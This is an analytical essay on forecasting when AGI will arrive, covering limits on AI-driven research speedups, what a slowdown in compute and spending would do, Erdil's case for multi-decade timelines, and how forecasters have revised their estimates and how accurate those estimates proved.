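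By the same calculation, for AI to speed up overall progress 1.7-fold, as in METR's findings, researchers would have to get through their work 3.2 times as fast. If AI helped only with engineering, engineering would have to go about 12 times as fast. Anthropic's staff reported a 12-fold gain across all of their work, which would make overall progress 3.4 times as fast. That is above the top of METR's range, so either the staff are overestimating their gain or the other inputs hold progress back more than assumed here.

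The limits matter more as automation advances. If AI made engineering instantaneous, researchers would still spend a quarter of their former time on everything else. They could work at most four times as fast, and overall progress could be at most about 1.9 times as fast. On these numbers, a skeptic could accept METR's estimate and still think the speedup has nearly reached its limit.

The remaining quarter would be mostly judgment, such as deciding which questions to ask and which results to believe. Current systems seem to be weakest at this. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that Claude can match or beat skilled people at running a well-specified experiment, but is still much worse at choosing goals. At OpenAI, very little of what agents write is high-level planning. Even on tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, researchers had to step in at least once in more than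 half of the successful cases.

How researchers divide their time now is only a rough guide to the limit, because they may change how they work. If engineering takes almost no time, they can test ten ideas instead of thinking hard about which one to test, as long as they have the compute. AI may also take over some of the judgment. METR saw signs that AI would soon make larger contributions on its own, and OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. If AI did all the engineering and half of the remaining quarter of the work, researchers could work eight times as fast, and overall progress would be about 2.7 times as fast as it would be without AI.

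## What if effort stops growing?

If fast-growing research effort raises the chance of early AGI, a slowdown in that growth must lower the chance of AGI in each later year. The drop can be large even if no one cuts research budgets.

If a field triples its research spending every year, two-thirds of everything it has ever spent falls in the latest year. If spending then freezes at that level, the next year adds 67% to the total instead of 200%. In Davidson's count, where a trial is a fixed percentage rise in total effort, the field gets through 46% as many trials in that first flat year as in its last year of growth. The figure falls to 15% by the fifth flat year and 8% by the tenth. If spending had been growing 11% a year, the field would still get through about half as many trials in its tenth flat year as in its last year of growth.

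The fall comes from assuming that each step takes more work than the last. In the search party example, every hour of searching was equally productive, so if the party stops growing at 80 people, its chance of success in each later hour stops rising but does not fall.

### How long can spending triple?

Anthropic is spending close to $40 billion a year on compute, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. If that sum tripled every year, it would reach $120 billion in 2027, close to the 0.4% of US output that the US spent on Apollo at its peak. It would pass $1 trillion in 2029. By 2032 it would reach $29 trillion, about a quarter of today's world output, and by 2034 it would be more than twice today's world output.

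The exact ceiling on spending has little effect on how long the growth can last. If investors would tolerate ten times as much spending as a skeptic expects, the growth would last only about two years longer than the skeptic thinks.

Compute would keep growing after spending leveled off, because chips get cheaper. Genewein and colleagues put growth in effective compute at about 11-fold a year: 2.5-fold from investment, 1.5-fold from cheaper chips and threefold from better algorithms. If only investment stopped growing, the rate would fall to 4.5-fold a year, and tenfold increases would come at 62% of the earlier pace. But if algorithms improve only because more compute lets researchers run more experiments, algorithmic progress would slow too, and tenfold increases would come at 31% of the earlier pace.

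### What a compute slowdown would do

Parker Whitfill, Ben Snodin and Joel Becker work out the second possibility in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. They measure progress by METR's time horizon, the length of software task that an AI system succeeds at 50% of the time. They start from two simplified regularities. From 2019 to 2025, the time horizon doubled every seven months, and the total compute used for research and training also grew at a constant rate.

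The derivation measures growth in doublings per year:

1. The time horizon depends on effective compute (training compute × efficiency of algorithms). Let γ be the percentage by which the horizon rises when effective compute rises 1%. Then the horizon grows at γ × (growth of training compute + growth of efficiency).
2. Efficiency follows Jones's research equation, with compute for experiments as the only input. In the long run it grows at r × growth of experimental compute, where r is the returns to research effort.
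3. If training and experiments keep fixed shares of total compute, both grow at the same rate, g. The horizon then grows at γ × (1 + r) × g.
4. The horizon's growth and g were both constant, so γ(1 + r) was too. If it stays constant, halving the growth of compute halves the growth of the horizon.

With γ at about 0.45 and r at about 0.95, compute growing 3.3-fold a year should double the horizon every 7.9 months, close to the observed seven. If spending stopped rising and compute grew only 1.5-fold a year as a result, the doubling time would lengthen from the observed seven months to about 21.

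The forecast depends on γ staying the same at larger scales. To check this, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker compared models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, since models in the same family use nearly the same algorithms. A straight line on logarithmic scales fitted well over about four orders of magnitude of training compute, though the gains leveled off somewhat for the largest models. Two families provide little evidence, and the horizons for Qwen came from other benchmarks, not METR's tasks.

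The forecast of future compute uses OpenAI's own spending projections, as reported in September 2025. Under those projections, compute stays near its old trend until about 2028 and then grows more slowly.

| Milestone | Delay compared with the old trend |
|---|---|
| One-week tasks, 50% success | 2 years |
| One-month tasks, 50% success | 4 years |
| One-month tasks, 80% success | 7 years |
| One-week tasks, 50% success, if γ falls as compute grows | 7 years |

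Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the doublings they need come after 2028. AGI is presumably harder than any milestone in the table, so on this model it would be delayed even more, unless it arrives before the slowdown.

The weak point is step 2, which leaves no role for labor. The three call this assumption contestable, and it rules out any acceleration from software alone. Including human researchers changes little, because staff numbers were growing too slowly to contribute much. With a weight of two-thirds on labor and OpenAI's staff growing 1.6-fold a year, halving the growth of compute still cuts the horizon's growth by about 45%.

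AI labor is a bigger challenge to the model, and the constant trend it starts from may already have ended. Lee (2026) reports in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at 12 hours in February 2026, twice the figure for the leading model of two months earlier. The confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours, so the jump could have been noise. But METR later found that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, mostly because AI was doing research, which suggests the jump was real. This is evidence against a model in which only compute matters, but it doesn't refute the model, because Anthropic's spending on research compute also rose almost fivefold in a year.

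### What could end the growth

Funding could limit research effort more suddenly than any other constraint. The five biggest technology companies' capital spending passed $400 billion in 2025 and should rise another 75% in 2026, according to the International Energy Agency's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. The agency says data centers now cost too much for companies to fund from their own balance sheets, so the pace of building depends on the returns lenders and shareholders expect.

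Those lenders are already heavily committed. The Bank of England estimates that the companies building AI data centers will issue more than $305 billion of debt in 2026 (Milliken and Seers, *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges*). That is over twice the previous year's total and about 8% of all investment-grade corporate bonds, according to World Journal's *英國央行：AI舉債暴增 金融風險升溫*. The companies owe more than $4 trillion if leases, guarantees and other off-balance-sheet commitments are included. The Bank thinks borrowing on this scale could push up real interest rates worldwide, which would make the next round of data centers more expensive.

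None of this shows that a crash is coming. Major share indices had fallen 4–6% in three months over doubts about AI and technology companies, but Reuters' *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* notes that the damage to other markets was limited. In July the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) had found little sign that AI firms were crowding out other borrowers. Still, a forecast that treats spending as a smooth trend could be wrong, because investors could change their minds and stop it within months.

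Investors may also slow down without panicking. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that when the next step costs hundreds of billions of dollars and the returns are uncertain, companies will build a bit, see what it earns and decide whether to continue. Larger projects also take longer to finish, so each round takes more time than the last.

Electricity and chips set a more gradual limit. In its November 2026 outlook, the IEA expects data centers to double their electricity use to 1,000 terawatt-hours by 2030. Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026) quotes the agency as saying that shortages of chip packaging, memory and power equipment hold that figure down. The agency tracks 93 large AI data centers by satellite. Their capacity grew tenfold in two years, to 17 gigawatts, but will reach only about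 50 gigawatts when all are complete. Keeping up that pace for much more than a year would therefore require projects the agency does not yet track.

Some of the missing equipment takes years to get. *The IEA Weighs in*, by currentclimatedp, gives lead times of two to three years for transformers, about five for gas turbines and one to two for high-end memory. New transmission lines can take several times as long as the power plants they connect, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI data center power demand will double by 2030*.

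Despite these shortages, the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has risen about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. But the leading laboratories' compute can't grow faster than that once their share of the world's chips stops rising. In the compute-slowdown model, slowing compute growth from 3.3-fold to 2.5-fold a year lengthens the doubling time of the horizon from seven months to about nine. Even 2.5-fold growth may be hard to sustain. The IEA expects electricity use at AI-focused data centers to triple between 2025 and 2030, or grow about 25% a year, so to keep up that pace chips would have to double their computation per unit of energy every year.

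Companies can't order more skilled people the way they order more chips. If the roughly 20,000 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind doubled every year, they would number more than a million within six years, far more than the companies could recruit from universities and from each other. This limit matters less because most of the recent growth in effort came from compute rather than people.

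Governments or the companies could also slow research deliberately. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down so that safety work could catch up, according to ETV Bharat, although Anthropic's own research was speeding up. OpenAI published its pretraining results partly to give future "pacing efforts" a shared yardstick. One METR employee, quoted by Mowshowitz, thought this kind of yardstick would work better than compute alone, because much of the acceleration seems to come from using compute more efficiently. A cap on compute might therefore slow progress less than intended.

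Genewein and colleagues think a large accident could make further scaling politically impossible, but they also expect military and economic rivalry to encourage it. Strict rules in one country might move the work to another. If a deliberate slowdown did happen, it would probably come when AGI looked close, and so make AGI less likely in the years a forecaster had considered most likely.

### Erdil's case for multi-decade timelines

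In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, Erdil (2025) bases a forecast on the expectation that growth will slow. Erdil, then at Epoch AI, gave a median of about 20 years until AI can do all remote work and a 30% chance that it happens within ten.

Erdil questions a common argument for AGI within a few years, that AI has come a long way in five years and doesn't have far to go, because it's unclear which trend this extends. No benchmark measures the ability to do all remote work, and extrapolating the decline in labor's share of the US economy would give a century or more. People seem to be extrapolating from how impressive AI feels, but nobody knows how impressive a system must be before it can do everyone's job.

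Erdil prefers revenue, particularly Nvidia's, because it covers chip sales to the whole industry. Erdil bases the target on wages for jobs that people can do from home. In the US, labor receives about 60% of output, and these jobs account for 46% of wages, or about $7.4 trillion a year. Multiplying by four for the whole world gives $30 trillion, which Erdil cuts to $20 trillion because other countries have fewer such jobs. If Nvidia's revenue kept growing at a constant percentage rate, it would reach $20 trillion in seven or eight years.

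Erdil expects growth in the revenue to slow. Since early 2023 it had grown by a roughly constant amount each quarter, so the percentage rate was already falling. Internet companies' revenue doubled every year in the 1990s but has doubled at most twice in real terms since 2000. In Erdil's preferred forecast, the growth rate falls by about 30% with each doubling.

The effect is easy to work out. Suppose that seven doublings remain and that the first takes a year.

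| Fall in growth rate per doubling | Years for seven doublings |
|---|---|
| None | 7 |
| 10% | 10 |
| 20% | 15 |
| 30% | 26 |
| 50% (a constant amount each year) | 127 |

Erdil says that the exact figure isn't crucial, and that any allowance for a slowdown leads to timelines of several decades. But in the table, a 10% fall adds only three years, so the conclusion depends on the slowdown being severe.

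A second argument concerns the compute needed to run AI workers. Erdil expects that replacing remote workers will at first take at least as much computation as their brains perform. If each brain performs 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, the world's brains together perform about 10²⁵. Nvidia's data center chips had a total capacity of about 4 × 10²¹ FLOP per second in late 2024, roughly 1/2,000 as much. In twenty years, $10 trillion a year would buy about ten times the computing capacity of all those brains. This argument also depends on growth slowing, because a stock of chips growing 2.5-fold a year would match the world's brains by about 2033.

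The argument is also about replacing workers in large numbers. A company could build a system that can do any remote job years before there are enough chips for it to do all of them, and an AI timeline is a forecast of when the first such system will be built. The argument bears on AGI mainly through cost, because software doesn't meet the definition if its computing costs more than a person's salary.

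The last part of the case is that AI research won't speed itself up much beforehand. Erdil thinks a researcher's job is about as hard to automate as remote work in general, and that the need for experiments and data would limit what a sudden surplus of AI researchers could achieve. He admits these arguments "are not very strong" and gives about a 10% chance that, within the decade, algorithmic progress will speed up tenfold for at least a few months without much more compute. The speedup at Anthropic is far smaller than that, but it does count against the expectation that little would accelerate until AI had automated much of the economy.

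### Could AGI arrive first, or AI labor fill the gap?

A limit on growth that takes effect in 2032 doesn't affect a forecast of AGI in 2029. In 2024, Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* estimated that chip supply would allow training runs 5,000 to 300,000 times larger than GPT-4's by the end of the decade. If training runs grew fourfold each year for seven years, they would be about 16,000 times larger, well within that range. The spending arithmetic also leaves room for a few more years of growth. AGI could arrive in those years, but the limits are not evidence that it will.

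The other reply is that AI labor and better algorithms could replace the growth that money no longer provides. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) concludes that there is a good chance compute won't hold back software-driven progress. Genewein and colleagues also point out that a company could multiply its AI researchers twentyfold within hours by moving chips from other work.

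The labor version of the compute-slowdown model gives a rough idea of how much this could help. If spending stops growing, compute rises only 1.5-fold a year, and with human researchers alone the time horizon grows at 45% of its old rate. If AI supplies most of the labor, and a flat budget buys four times as much of it each year, in line with Genewein and colleagues' estimate of falling costs, the horizon grows at 76% of its old rate. With a labor weight of one-third instead of two-thirds, the increase is smaller, from 39% to 52%.

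In this model, AI labor makes up for some but not all of the lost growth. Even this is optimistic, because the fourfold figure depends on software efficiency improving as fast as before. AI labor could make up for anywhere from none to all of the lost growth, depending on how easily labor substitutes for experiments.

### The shape of the forecast

A forecaster who expects rapid growth followed by a slowdown should put a lot of probability on the years of growth and spread the rest thinly over a long period afterward. The table shows this pattern using Davidson's first compute method, updated to the end of 2026. Compute for the largest training run grows fourfold a year through 2031, then either continues at that rate or slows to 1.5-fold a year from cheaper chips alone.

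| Period | Average chance of AGI per year, growth continues | Average chance per year, growth slows after 2031 |
|---|---|---|
| 2027–2031 | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| 2032–2036 | 1.0% | 0.3% |
| 2037–2046 | 0.9% | 0.3% |

The levels are low because the method ignores what AI can already do. The important result here is the drop of about 70% after 2031. The middle column is only for comparison, since by 2039 a single training run would cost more than the world's output.

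The slowdown does not change the chance of AGI by 2031, but it pushes the 50% date back to about 2292. Two forecasters could therefore agree about the next five years and still report 50% dates centuries apart. Nobody knows when growth will slow, so a careful forecast would replace the abrupt slowdown with a gradual one, running from perhaps 2028 to the mid-2030s.

The forecast also depends on why growth slows. If investors stop paying because new models disappoint them, that is evidence that AGI is hard, and the later probabilities should fall by more than the lost compute implies. A shortage of electrical transformers is not evidence about how hard AGI is, and it may be temporary. The IEA thinks investment in power equipment and chip factories could allow faster growth again after 2030, which would make the later probabilities rise a second time.

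Erdil's own forecast implies hardly any drop in the yearly chance of AI that can do all remote work. A 30% chance in the first ten years and a median of twenty years imply a yearly chance of about 3.5% in the first decade and, if such AI hasn't arrived by then, 3.3% in the second. Slower growth in spending should by itself lower the second figure much more. But Erdil also expects AI to automate more and more of the economy, which would eventually pay for more chips, data and research and so keep the later chance up.

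## How have forecasters weighed the argument, and how have their forecasts fared?

In 2023, researchers who rated the main explicit models of AI timelines still gave nearly half the weight to analogies with past technologies. The forecasts that moved most in 2026 are based instead on trends within AI. Rising research effort explains part of that change, but most forecasters who moved their dates earlier seem to have reacted to what AI systems could do or, most recently, to signs that AI was speeding up research.

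### How much weight did analogies get?

In a 2023 review, Epoch AI compared ten forecasts of AGI or transformative AI, five from explicit models and five based on judgment. Eight staff members rated how much they trusted each forecast relative to the others in its group, and the last column shows the average of their ratings.

| Forecast | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | 50% year | Weight in its group |
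|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Models based on analogy** | | | | | |
| Davidson's semi-informative priors | 6% | 11% | 20% | After 2100 | 0.28 |
| Economic doublings | 3% | 8% | 21% | After 2100 | 0.16 |
| Straight line through past discoveries | 4% | 8% | 15% | After 3000 | 0.03 |
| **Models of how AI might be built** | | | | | |
| Cotra's biological anchors | 8% | 47% | 78% | 2052 | 0.50 |
| Simulating a whole human brain | 1% | 25% | 88% | 2064 | 0.03 |
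| **Judgment** | | | | | |
| Samotsvety, a team of successful forecasters | 28% | 60% | 89% | 2043 | 0.40 |
| Metaculus, a website that combines users' predictions | 29% | 63% | 83% | 2039 | 0.23 |
| Cotra's personal forecast | 15% | 60% | 97% | 2040 | 0.17 |
| Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of Open Philanthropy | 24% | 44% | 67% | 2060 | 0.12 |
| 2022 survey of AI researchers | 12% | 40% | 74% | 2059 | 0.08 |

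Some of these figures are rough because Epoch AI filled gaps in the forecasts by fitting smooth curves. Karnofsky, for instance, had said only that the chance by 2036 was above 10%, but the fitted curve gives 24% by 2030.

The two kinds of model differed mostly in their forecasts for the middle of the century. The analogies gave a probability of 3% to 6% by 2030 and about 10% by 2050, while Cotra's model gave 8% and 47%. Epoch AI's weighted average of all five models was 27% by 2050, and leaving out the analogies would have raised it to about 46%. Epoch AI explains that analogy-based models assign a lot of probability to dates centuries ahead, which in practice allows for several breakthroughs that nobody has foreseen. Models of how AI might be built instead extend the growth of inputs that people already understand.

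Epoch AI's staff disagreed widely about which approach to trust, with the total weight on analogies ranging from 16% to 79%. Davidson's model got the most weight of the three models, and the straight-line model, which doesn't account for growth in effort, got almost none. That fits the objection about effort, although Epoch AI doesn't give that objection as the reason.

The judgment-based forecasts differed from both kinds of model in the near term, with a 12% to 29% chance by 2030. Epoch AI thinks most of these forecasters were relying on recent progress in machine learning, which is evidence about capabilities, and on trends in research inputs, which are the basis of the argument about effort. How much each contributed can't be inferred from a single probability, but changes in the forecasts over time give a better indication.

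### What changed forecasters' minds?

Some forecasters clearly expected AGI sooner because of rising research effort. Davidson's estimated probability of AGI by 2036 doubled from 4% to 8% when he took researchers and compute into account. His 2023 model, which includes research automation, originally put AGI at around 2040. Compute and algorithms then improved faster than the model assumed, and with updated figures its median falls in the late 2020s or early 2030s.

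Cotra's personal median forecast for transformative AI moved from about 2050 to 2040 in two years. Epoch AI highlights two reasons for the change: Cotra lowered the bar for what would count as transformative and became more confident that scaling up deep learning would be enough to reach it. Neither reason concerns how fast research effort grows. Samotsvety's forecast also moved earlier after September 2022, and Epoch AI attributes much of this to the team's shift from outside-view to inside-view models.

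Surveys of AI researchers also moved toward earlier dates, but they don't show why. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that respondents gave high-level machine intelligence a 50% chance of arriving by 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in December 2024. Training compute grew very quickly throughout, yet the date moved two years earlier between the 2016 and 2022 surveys and twelve years earlier between 2022 and 2023. ChatGPT came out between those last two surveys, and the surprise it caused seems to explain the sudden change better than compute growth that was already under way.

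Individual forecasters have moved their dates both earlier and later. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) tracked researchers and forecasters who had published at least two precise estimates. Most brought their dates forward between 2023 and early 2025. Several then pushed them back during 2025, including the Metaculus community and Anthropic's Dario Amodei. Everyone who revised a forecast between January and April 2026 moved it earlier. Spending on AI research grew through all three periods, so these forecasters can't have been basing their dates on spending alone.

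The AI Futures Project gives the most detailed reasons. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast for the full automation of coding moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. They had concluded that the length of coding task AI could complete was doubling about every four months rather than every five and a half. Claude Opus 4.6 also impressed Kokotajlo enough that he cut his estimate of the task length required for full automation from three years to one.

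By August the group was also extrapolating from coding speedups and company revenue, and all three methods gave similar dates. The group used revenue to measure how capable AI had become, whereas the economic argument treats revenue as a source of money for research.

The largest revision came in November 2026, after METR's report on the speedup at Anthropic. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast. Under even their most aggressive model, set up less than three months earlier, the chance of this happening by then was less than 4%. Lifland's median for an AI that could replace all of a company's human researchers moved from about 2030 to 2027. The revision was mostly a response to the research effort that AI systems supply, rather than to growth in budgets and staff.

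Ryan Greenblatt revised his forecast in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* because of AI capabilities. He had expected AI to handle software tasks about four times as long as those in METR's tests when the results were easy and inexpensive to check, but the actual factor seemed to be around 20.

### What do forecasters say now?

The forecasts made in late 2026 are about different events. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) uses one of the most precise definitions. AGI must outperform 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. Forecasters predicted when most of the institute's panel would agree that such a system existed.

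Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports a much smaller survey by the outlet Cybernews, which asked 103 AI researchers about a looser definition with no cost limit. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz thinks the AI Futures Project's new forecast goes somewhat too far.

| Who and when | What they forecast | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI that makes human AI researchers unnecessary | Likely in 2027 |
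| Mowshowitz, November 2026 | The same | Somewhat below 50% in 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Cybernews survey, October 2026 | A wide range of intellectual tasks at the level of a well-trained person | 22% say it exists; another 44% expect it within five years |
| Superforecasters on the institute's panel, April–May 2026 | AGI as the panel defines it | 2047, if before 2100 |
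| Experts on the same panel | The same | 2050, if before 2100 |
| Metaculus, early 2026 | Several sets of capability tests, some including robotics | Around 2030 |
| Erdil, 2025 | AI that can do all remote work | About 2045 |
| AI researchers, December 2024 | Every task, better and more cheaply than people | 2042 |
| The same survey | Every occupation | 2098 |

The Metaculus figure comes from Sarma and colleagues, who note that these forecasts had once put AGI about fifty years away.

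The panel's dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, so a forecaster who thinks AGI may never come can still give an early date. The median expert gave an 80% chance of AGI before 2100 and, if that happened, a 25% chance that it would come by 2039. Together, these give roughly a 20% chance of AGI by 2039. The panel answered before METR's report on Anthropic.

Lifland and colleagues call for a pause in AI development, but their forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows it. Their figures are therefore estimates of what is technically possible, and a prediction that allowed for government action should be somewhat later.

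The 56-year gap between the forecasts for tasks and occupations shows how much wording matters. A machine that can do every task could presumably do every occupation, so the date for occupations should not be later. The survey paper can't fully explain the gap. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends combining both questions and reporting a range. For an earlier round, that range ran from a 20% chance by 2048 to an 80% chance by 2103. The sample may also skew toward later dates, because researchers at the leading companies publish less and so received fewer invitations.

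Different definitions of AGI don't explain all the disagreement. Sarma and colleagues point out that people with similar training who work in the same organization and look at the same data often reach very different conclusions. One possible reason is that they disagree about how much is still missing. But people who think a breakthrough is needed don't always expect a long wait. In the Cybernews survey, 52% said AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough and two-thirds said it already exists or will within five years, so at least 18% held both views.

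Naam doubts the earliest dates because the gap between benchmark tasks and real work seems to be growing. Greenblatt also found that AI completes shorter tasks in real company work than on benchmarks, but put the difference at a factor of two or three and saw no sign that it was growing rapidly. Naam's data run to October 2026, so the gap may have widened since Greenblatt looked.

### How accurate have they been?

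Nobody can yet score the AGI forecasts, but many forecasters also predicted nearer events. The writer Benjamin Todd checked a range of these predictions and found that almost everyone had underestimated AI progress, with superforecasters and the general public furthest off (*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, 2026). In August 2025, Todd predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. That was higher than most forecasts, but AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

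Revenue also grew faster than expected. Superforecasters thought OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue would reach $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but it passed $100 billion in July. The largest miss was in mathematics. In the December 2024 survey, the median researcher expected AI to solve a major open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, and that it had solved hundreds of other important open problems by October.

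Some forecasts were accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, almost exactly right. The same forecasters expected 60% on a test of simple computer use, where AI reached 73%, and their forecast for a cybersecurity test was 20 points too low. Most of the forecasters Todd checked were right that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment. The errors were mainly about revenue and about capabilities, which the date of AGI depends on.

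*AI 2027*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, was among the most accurate forecasts despite its reputation for being extreme. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress was at about 65% of the pace the scenario described, a figure they later raised to about 75%. They were grading their own work, but Todd also ranks the scenario highly. Company leaders were only a little too optimistic. Todd says it would have worked quite well to assume that whatever they predicted within six months would take six to eighteen.

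These results are a limited guide to who is right about AGI. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* warns that people who are good at forecasting near-term events may do worse on radically new ones decades ahead.

### Did it help to stress rising effort?

The argument has helped forecasters predict inputs to AI development. Cotra reasoned from economic incentives and came much closer on training costs than the superforecasters did. The argument's record on dates is mixed. In about 2000, Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg extrapolated growth in computing power and each predicted AGI in the late 2020s, which now looks far better than most forecasts of the time. But Hans Moravec had used the same approach in 1988 to predict AGI by 2010. Computing power did grow in both cases, and the forecasts differed because nobody knew how much of it AGI would require.

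Accounting for rising budgets would not have been enough to prevent the recent forecasting errors either. Todd predicted progress that was too slow, mainly because it was unclear in early 2025 whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, and many of the forecasts assumed a rate between the old trend and the new one. Epoch AI traced the faster progress to a new method, reasoning models.

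The AI Futures Project's December 2025 model moved the group's forecast dates several years later, largely because it assumed smaller early speedups from research automation. But on METR's figures, AI's contribution in late 2026 was about five months ahead of the original *AI 2027* scenario, so the group's earlier forecast was more accurate, at least on this point. Most of the other measures ran behind the scenario, so it was partly right, but for reasons the group had not expected.

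Davidson's 8% is harder to judge. Events with an 8% chance should happen about one time in twelve, so AGI arriving by 2036 would not refute the estimate, though it would be evidence for forecasters who gave a higher number. Epoch AI reports a 6% chance of AGI by 2030 from Davidson's model and 28% from Samotsvety. AGI by 2030 would favor Samotsvety's forecast by nearly five to one. No AGI by then would favor Davidson's by only 1.3 to one (94% to 72%), so several more years without AGI would do little to show which forecast was better.

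Davidson's inputs are easier to check, and spending on compute has far exceeded what Davidson assumed. But correcting the spending assumption raises the first compute method's estimated probability of AGI by 2036 only from about 10% to 11%. If that estimate is much too low, the main reason is that the method leaves out the abilities of the systems built with this compute.

### Are analogies still useful?

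The best reason to keep using analogies with past technologies is that direct evidence of AI progress is hard to turn into a date for AGI. AI can win mathematics contests and still lack something that AGI needs, and nobody can say with confidence how much is missing. Analogies help forecasters allow for the fact that ambitious projects often take much longer than the people working on them expect. They also provide a starting point that doesn't change with each new model, which is useful given the repeated reversals in forecasts since 2023.

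The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scored the 2022 tournament and found that individual forecasters did no better than two mechanical rules, one assuming no change and the other extending the current trend. This result supports analogies with past technologies less than it may seem to. The rules did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events or slow-moving quantities, and extending current trends in AI gives a much earlier date for AGI than comparing AI with the steam engine does.

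The case for dropping analogies is that they suit someone with less evidence than forecasters now have. Davidson imagines a person in isolation who knows only how much effort researchers have made and that they have not succeeded. Forecasters today can also test the systems, measure how quickly they improve and observe them doing AI research. A forecast based only on analogies would be the same whether the field had made no progress in seventy years or had almost succeeded.

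Bayes' rule shows how much the starting point still matters after a forecaster considers everything known about AI capabilities. Suppose the forecaster starts with Davidson's 4%, which is based on calendar years, or with the 8% that allows for research effort. The new odds are the starting odds multiplied by the strength of the evidence, which is how many times likelier that evidence would be if AGI were coming by 2036 than if it weren't.

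| Strength of the evidence | Chance by 2036, starting from 4% | Chance by 2036, starting from 8% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 8% |
| 5 times | 17% | 30% |
| 20 times | 45% | 63% |
| 200 times | 89% | 95% |

Correcting for rising effort adds 13 to 18 percentage points when the evidence is moderately strong, but only about five when it is overwhelming. The expert panel's rough 20% chance by 2039 implies evidence that multiplies the odds of AGI by three to six, and at that level the choice of starting point still matters. A forecaster who gives AGI an even chance before 2028 must think the evidence multiplies the odds by more than ten, and probably by far more for 2036, so whether the analogies allowed for rising effort hardly matters to that forecast.
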